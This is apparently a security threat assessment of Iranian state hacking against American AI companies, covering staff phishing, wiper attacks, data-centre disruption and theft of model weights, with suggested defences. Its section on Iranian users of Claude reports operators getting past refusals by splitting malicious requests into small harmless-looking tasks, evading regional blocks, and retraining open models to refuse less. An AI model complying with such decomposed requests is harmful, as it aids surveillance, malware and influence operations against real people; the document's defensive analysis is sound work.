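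Military work does not explain why JP Morgan and Tesla were on the list. Rezaei's remarks about American families' investments suggest that Iran also wants to frighten investors and so make another war more damaging for Washington. A company could become a target because it is famous and valuable, even if it has no military customers. An executive's remarks could also be enough to make a company a target, as Adelson's were for Las Vegas Sands.

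Iran also wants its own AI. In 2021 Ali Khamenei called for the country to become one of the world's ten leaders in the field, and in March 2025 officials presented a prototype of a national AI platform based on open-source software. The main obstacle is hardware, because American law forbids companies to sell Iran advanced AI processors and Iran has no factory that can make them. Smugglers can bring in some processors, but leading developers train their models on tens of thousands at a time.

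Simorgh, a supercomputer that Iran unveiled in 2021, shows the gap in computing power. Its announced speed was 0.56 petaflops, or 560 trillion calculations a second. A single server with eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, which went on sale a year later, has about the same peak speed at the same numerical precision. Iran has probably acquired better machines since, but it is unlikely to have any on the scale of Stargate UAE.

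The shortage makes it much harder for Iran to train a model than to run one. One terabyte of model weights barely fits in the memory of a server with eight Nvidia H200 processors. Iran could probably find a few such servers, enough for a team of hackers or analysts but not for a popular chatbot. Stealing weights would therefore give Iran a model that it could not train itself.

AI companies also store customers' conversations, which may include those of dissidents. Iran's services have targeted phone and airline records to track dissidents, which suggests they would probably value chat records too. Employees may know about military contracts, unreleased models and how the company detects Iranian users. Company secrets can also reach Iran without hacking. Prosecutors allege this happened in the Google processor case, though they did not accuse the Iranian state.

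### How Iranians already use American models

Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, but Iranian users got around this with VPNs, which hide a user's location, and foreign phone numbers. The company's September 2026 report describes several groups of them:

| Users | What they used Claude for | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Three state propaganda institutions | Campaign plans, invented personas and messages in six languages | IRGC-aligned channels shared some of the material |
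| Two units linked to Iran's domestic security forces | Surveillance software and analysis of 155,216 tweets | One unit released a browser extension that collected people's identities; the other picked out 39 opposition accounts |
| An Iran-linked operator | Automated profiles of hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora; disguising malware | No break-in described |
| An Iran-linked operator | Handbooks for targeting US warships, compiled from public data | No attack described |
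| An operator using free accounts | Malware and phishing pages aimed at Iranians; tools for copying Microsoft mailboxes | Building and testing, not live operations |

Anthropic categorized the malware cases as surveillance rather than hacking, and did not publicly link any of them to APT42, MuddyWater or the other established groups.

The profiling of people in Israel and the diaspora is the most relevant case for an AI company's staff. The operator started with a list of names and had software add public information about each person. Someone could do the same with a list of engineers from LinkedIn. In the naval case, the operator similarly compiled names of American personnel from the captions of public military photographs.

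Claude's safeguards worked unevenly. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the operator with free accounts, but refused less consistently when that operator split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. It refused the domestic security units' explicit requests to profile people, but helped write much of their surveillance software. The propagandists were careful not to reveal their location, but repeatedly told Claude which institutions they worked for.

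On 8 October OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian operation it called "Bogus Bylines". CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them to real news outlets, which published nearly 100. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the operators credited the articles to seven invented Western journalists and became more active after the war began.

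OpenAI studied this operation together with a Russian one and found that campaigns placing stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than those relying on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Editors who published the articles gave them an audience that the operators could not have built themselves.

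Bans disrupt such users but may not stop them. OpenAI banned a probably Iranian operation in August 2024, and OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reports that the company banned it again after its operators returned to write short comments in English and Spanish, which fake accounts posted on X.

### Whether Iran still has a reason to steal weights

An account with an AI company gives Iranian operators a good model for little or no money, and the model runs on the company's processors. But the company can read their requests, refuse them and close the account. Operators who want to avoid this can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run. They can also retrain it to refuse less.

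Anthropic found that a consultant had used Claude to design a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. Anthropic closed the account, but the finished system kept working because it ran on models stored on the service's own computers.

Instead of breaking into an AI company, Iran could also use distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation takes far less computing power than building a leading model from scratch, but it still needs processors that Iran struggles to get.

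These alternatives remove most of Iran's practical reason to steal weights, since it does not need the world's best model to write phishing emails or fake articles. The remaining motive is to have a model that is stronger than any open one and that no company monitors, possibly one its developer has not released. Some criminals already want unreleased models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model and failed each time.

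Iran might also steal weights to embarrass a company. Its front personas usually publish what they take, and a leading American model would attract more attention than leaked emails. Nobody has reported such a plan, and a state with a powerful model might prefer to keep it to itself. Iran's chip shortage would not prevent publication, because publishing weights doesn't require running the model. Iran would have more reason to steal weights if developers stopped publishing strong open-weight models or kept their best systems for internal use.

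### RAND's tiers of attacker

Sella Nevo and colleagues (2024), in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, sort attackers into five tiers of "operational capacity". Each tier describes the effort behind one operation:

| Tier | Type of operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
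| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber institution | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The upper tiers also require better skills, tools and existing access. Most known Iranian operations fit OC2 or OC3. A few people could run a phishing campaign against scholars. The attacks on Las Vegas Sands and Albania look like the work of a small professional team over several months.

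Iran has the money and staff for an OC4 operation. Charming Kitten's Department 40 alone had about 60 known staff, and $10 million is not much for a state. Skill is the greater limit, since Iranian groups rarely use zero-days and often fail to keep their work secret. Iran is probably a strong OC3 attacker that might manage an OC4 operation against one target it considered important enough.

The tiers date from May 2024, and their staffing figures probably overstate how many people an attacker needs now. Anthropic found that AI had largely closed the gap in labour and tools between well-funded state groups and individuals. That helps a group like Iran's, which has people and patience but few specialists. Iran's rivals benefit just as much, but that doesn't reduce the threat Iran poses to a defender.

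### Five outcomes compared

These ratings are for a large American AI company with ordinary good security, including multi-factor authentication, monitoring and backups. They cover the next year, if Iran and the United States remain in conflict. They are judgements based on publicly known cases, not measured probabilities.

| Outcome | Motive | Means | Likely harm | Tier probably needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
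| Stolen staff accounts | High | High for private accounts, moderate for work accounts | Low to moderate, unless the account leads further | OC2 |
| Exposure or intimidation of staff | High | High | Small for the company, possibly grave for the person | OC1–OC2 |
| Wiped company systems | Moderate to high | Moderate | High | OC3 |
| Disrupted data centres | High | High in the Gulf with drones, low by hacking | High locally, moderate for a global company | OC3–OC4 by hacking |
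| Stolen model weights | Low to moderate | Low | Potentially very high | OC4 |

One attack can lead to another. A stolen account may give hackers the names of people to threaten, or an administrator's login they can use to deploy data-wiping malware.

### Stolen accounts and threats to staff

Suppose Iranian hackers phish *n* employees, each with the same chance *p* of losing an account. Each employee stays safe with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them stay safe with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The hackers therefore get at least one account with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

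The Mabna Institute got into about 8 per cent of the professors' accounts it targeted, many of which were protected only by a password. At that success rate, hackers who target 50 people have about a 98 per cent chance of getting into at least one account. At Charming Kitten's 2019 rate of four accounts out of 241, the chance is about 57 per cent. If hardware keys and good monitoring reduce the success rate to 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

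The last value of *p* is an assumption, because nobody has published a success rate for Iranian phishing against staff with hardware keys. The formula also treats each attempt as independent, but an employee who reports a message can protect everyone else, and hackers who steal an account can write to other employees from a colleague's address.

A company that gives hardware keys to its engineers but leaves a few contractors with passwords keeps much of the risk. If 45 of the 50 employees have a *p* of 0.001 but five still have one of 0.08, the chance of at least one theft rises from 5 per cent to about 37 per cent. Hardware keys for every work account, without weaker backup methods, would reduce the rating for those accounts from moderate to low. Private accounts would remain easier to steal unless the company also paid for keys to protect them.

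Hackers can also go through a supplier. The Russian-speaking group that wanted a pre-release Claude model tricked one AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over its API keys, the passwords that programs use to access a model. The group then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days with similar techniques. Anthropic said its own systems were not compromised. Iranian groups already break into suppliers to reach the suppliers' clients, so they could plausibly use the same method. A company can limit the damage from stolen keys by restricting each key to one task and known addresses, and by having it expire soon.

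Iran can expose or threaten staff without hacking anything, as Handala did with names probably copied from LinkedIn. Employees in Israel or the Gulf face the most direct danger, because Iran can also reach them there with missiles, drones or paid recruits. Iran may also threaten staff through relatives who live in Iran.

Better passwords do little to prevent this. Warning engineers promptly and helping them with home security would lower the harm rating more than the means rating, because most engineers cannot hide where they work.

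### Wiped systems and disrupted data centres

Iran has a motive and a method for wiping an AI company's computers. A company that supplies models to the US military is a more obvious target than Stryker was. The hackers who attacked Stryker apparently needed only one administrator's account to begin. A similar attack on an AI company could erase laptops and stop research for weeks. It would do more damage if the same administrators also controlled the training servers.

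The rating for means would fall to low at a company that required a second person to approve mass erasure and gave its training servers separate administrators. Backups that everyday accounts cannot reach would reduce the harm, but every extra copy of model weights is another copy that could be stolen. Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping weights on a small number of closely controlled systems. A company can keep a backup while limiting the risk of theft by encrypting an offline copy and storing the decryption key elsewhere.

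Drones are a greater danger to Gulf data centres than hackers are. Air defences reduce the risk but cannot remove it, and the loss of two availability zones at once shows that spreading data within one country is not enough. In March Amazon helped customers move to other regions. An AI company can also move a chatbot to another region if it has spare processors there. A large training run is harder to move because it needs thousands of closely connected processors, so the company should at least save the run's progress in another region.

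If a data centre is beyond the range of Iran's drones, hackers would have to disrupt its cooling or power through the industrial controllers that run them. The rating for hacking stays low as long as those controllers are off the internet and have independent safety cut-outs.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

To steal a model's weights, hackers have to reach the servers that hold them, get past any encryption and copy a very large amount of data. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their best models, but a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up one terabyte.

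Hackers would take about 2.2 hours to copy one terabyte out of a network at 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for an office connection, and 100 days at 10 gigabytes a day. Both figures assume that they transfer data at the full rate without interruption and do not compress the files.

Iranian hackers have the patience for a hundred-day operation, since OilRig once spent eight months in a government network. But they would have to send out data every day while staying unnoticed next to the company's most closely guarded files. If the company found them after 11 days, the median for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2024, they would have 110 gigabytes, or 11 per cent of the model, which would be of little use for running it.

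Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its model weights. Such a limit works only if it covers every route out of those systems and hackers cannot change it. It also does not stop an insider from copying the weights to a portable drive, since a drive that holds a terabyte fits in a pocket. The company therefore needs to control physical access and require two people to approve any copy. Photographing the weights from a screen, as the engineers in the Google case allegedly did with confidential documents, is impractical because one terabyte would take about 200 million photographs at 5,000 characters each.

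These controls would probably keep the rating for Iran's means of stealing weights low even if its hackers got into the office network. The rating would rise to moderate without them, because one stolen administrator's login could be enough to steal the weights, and copying them might take only an afternoon.
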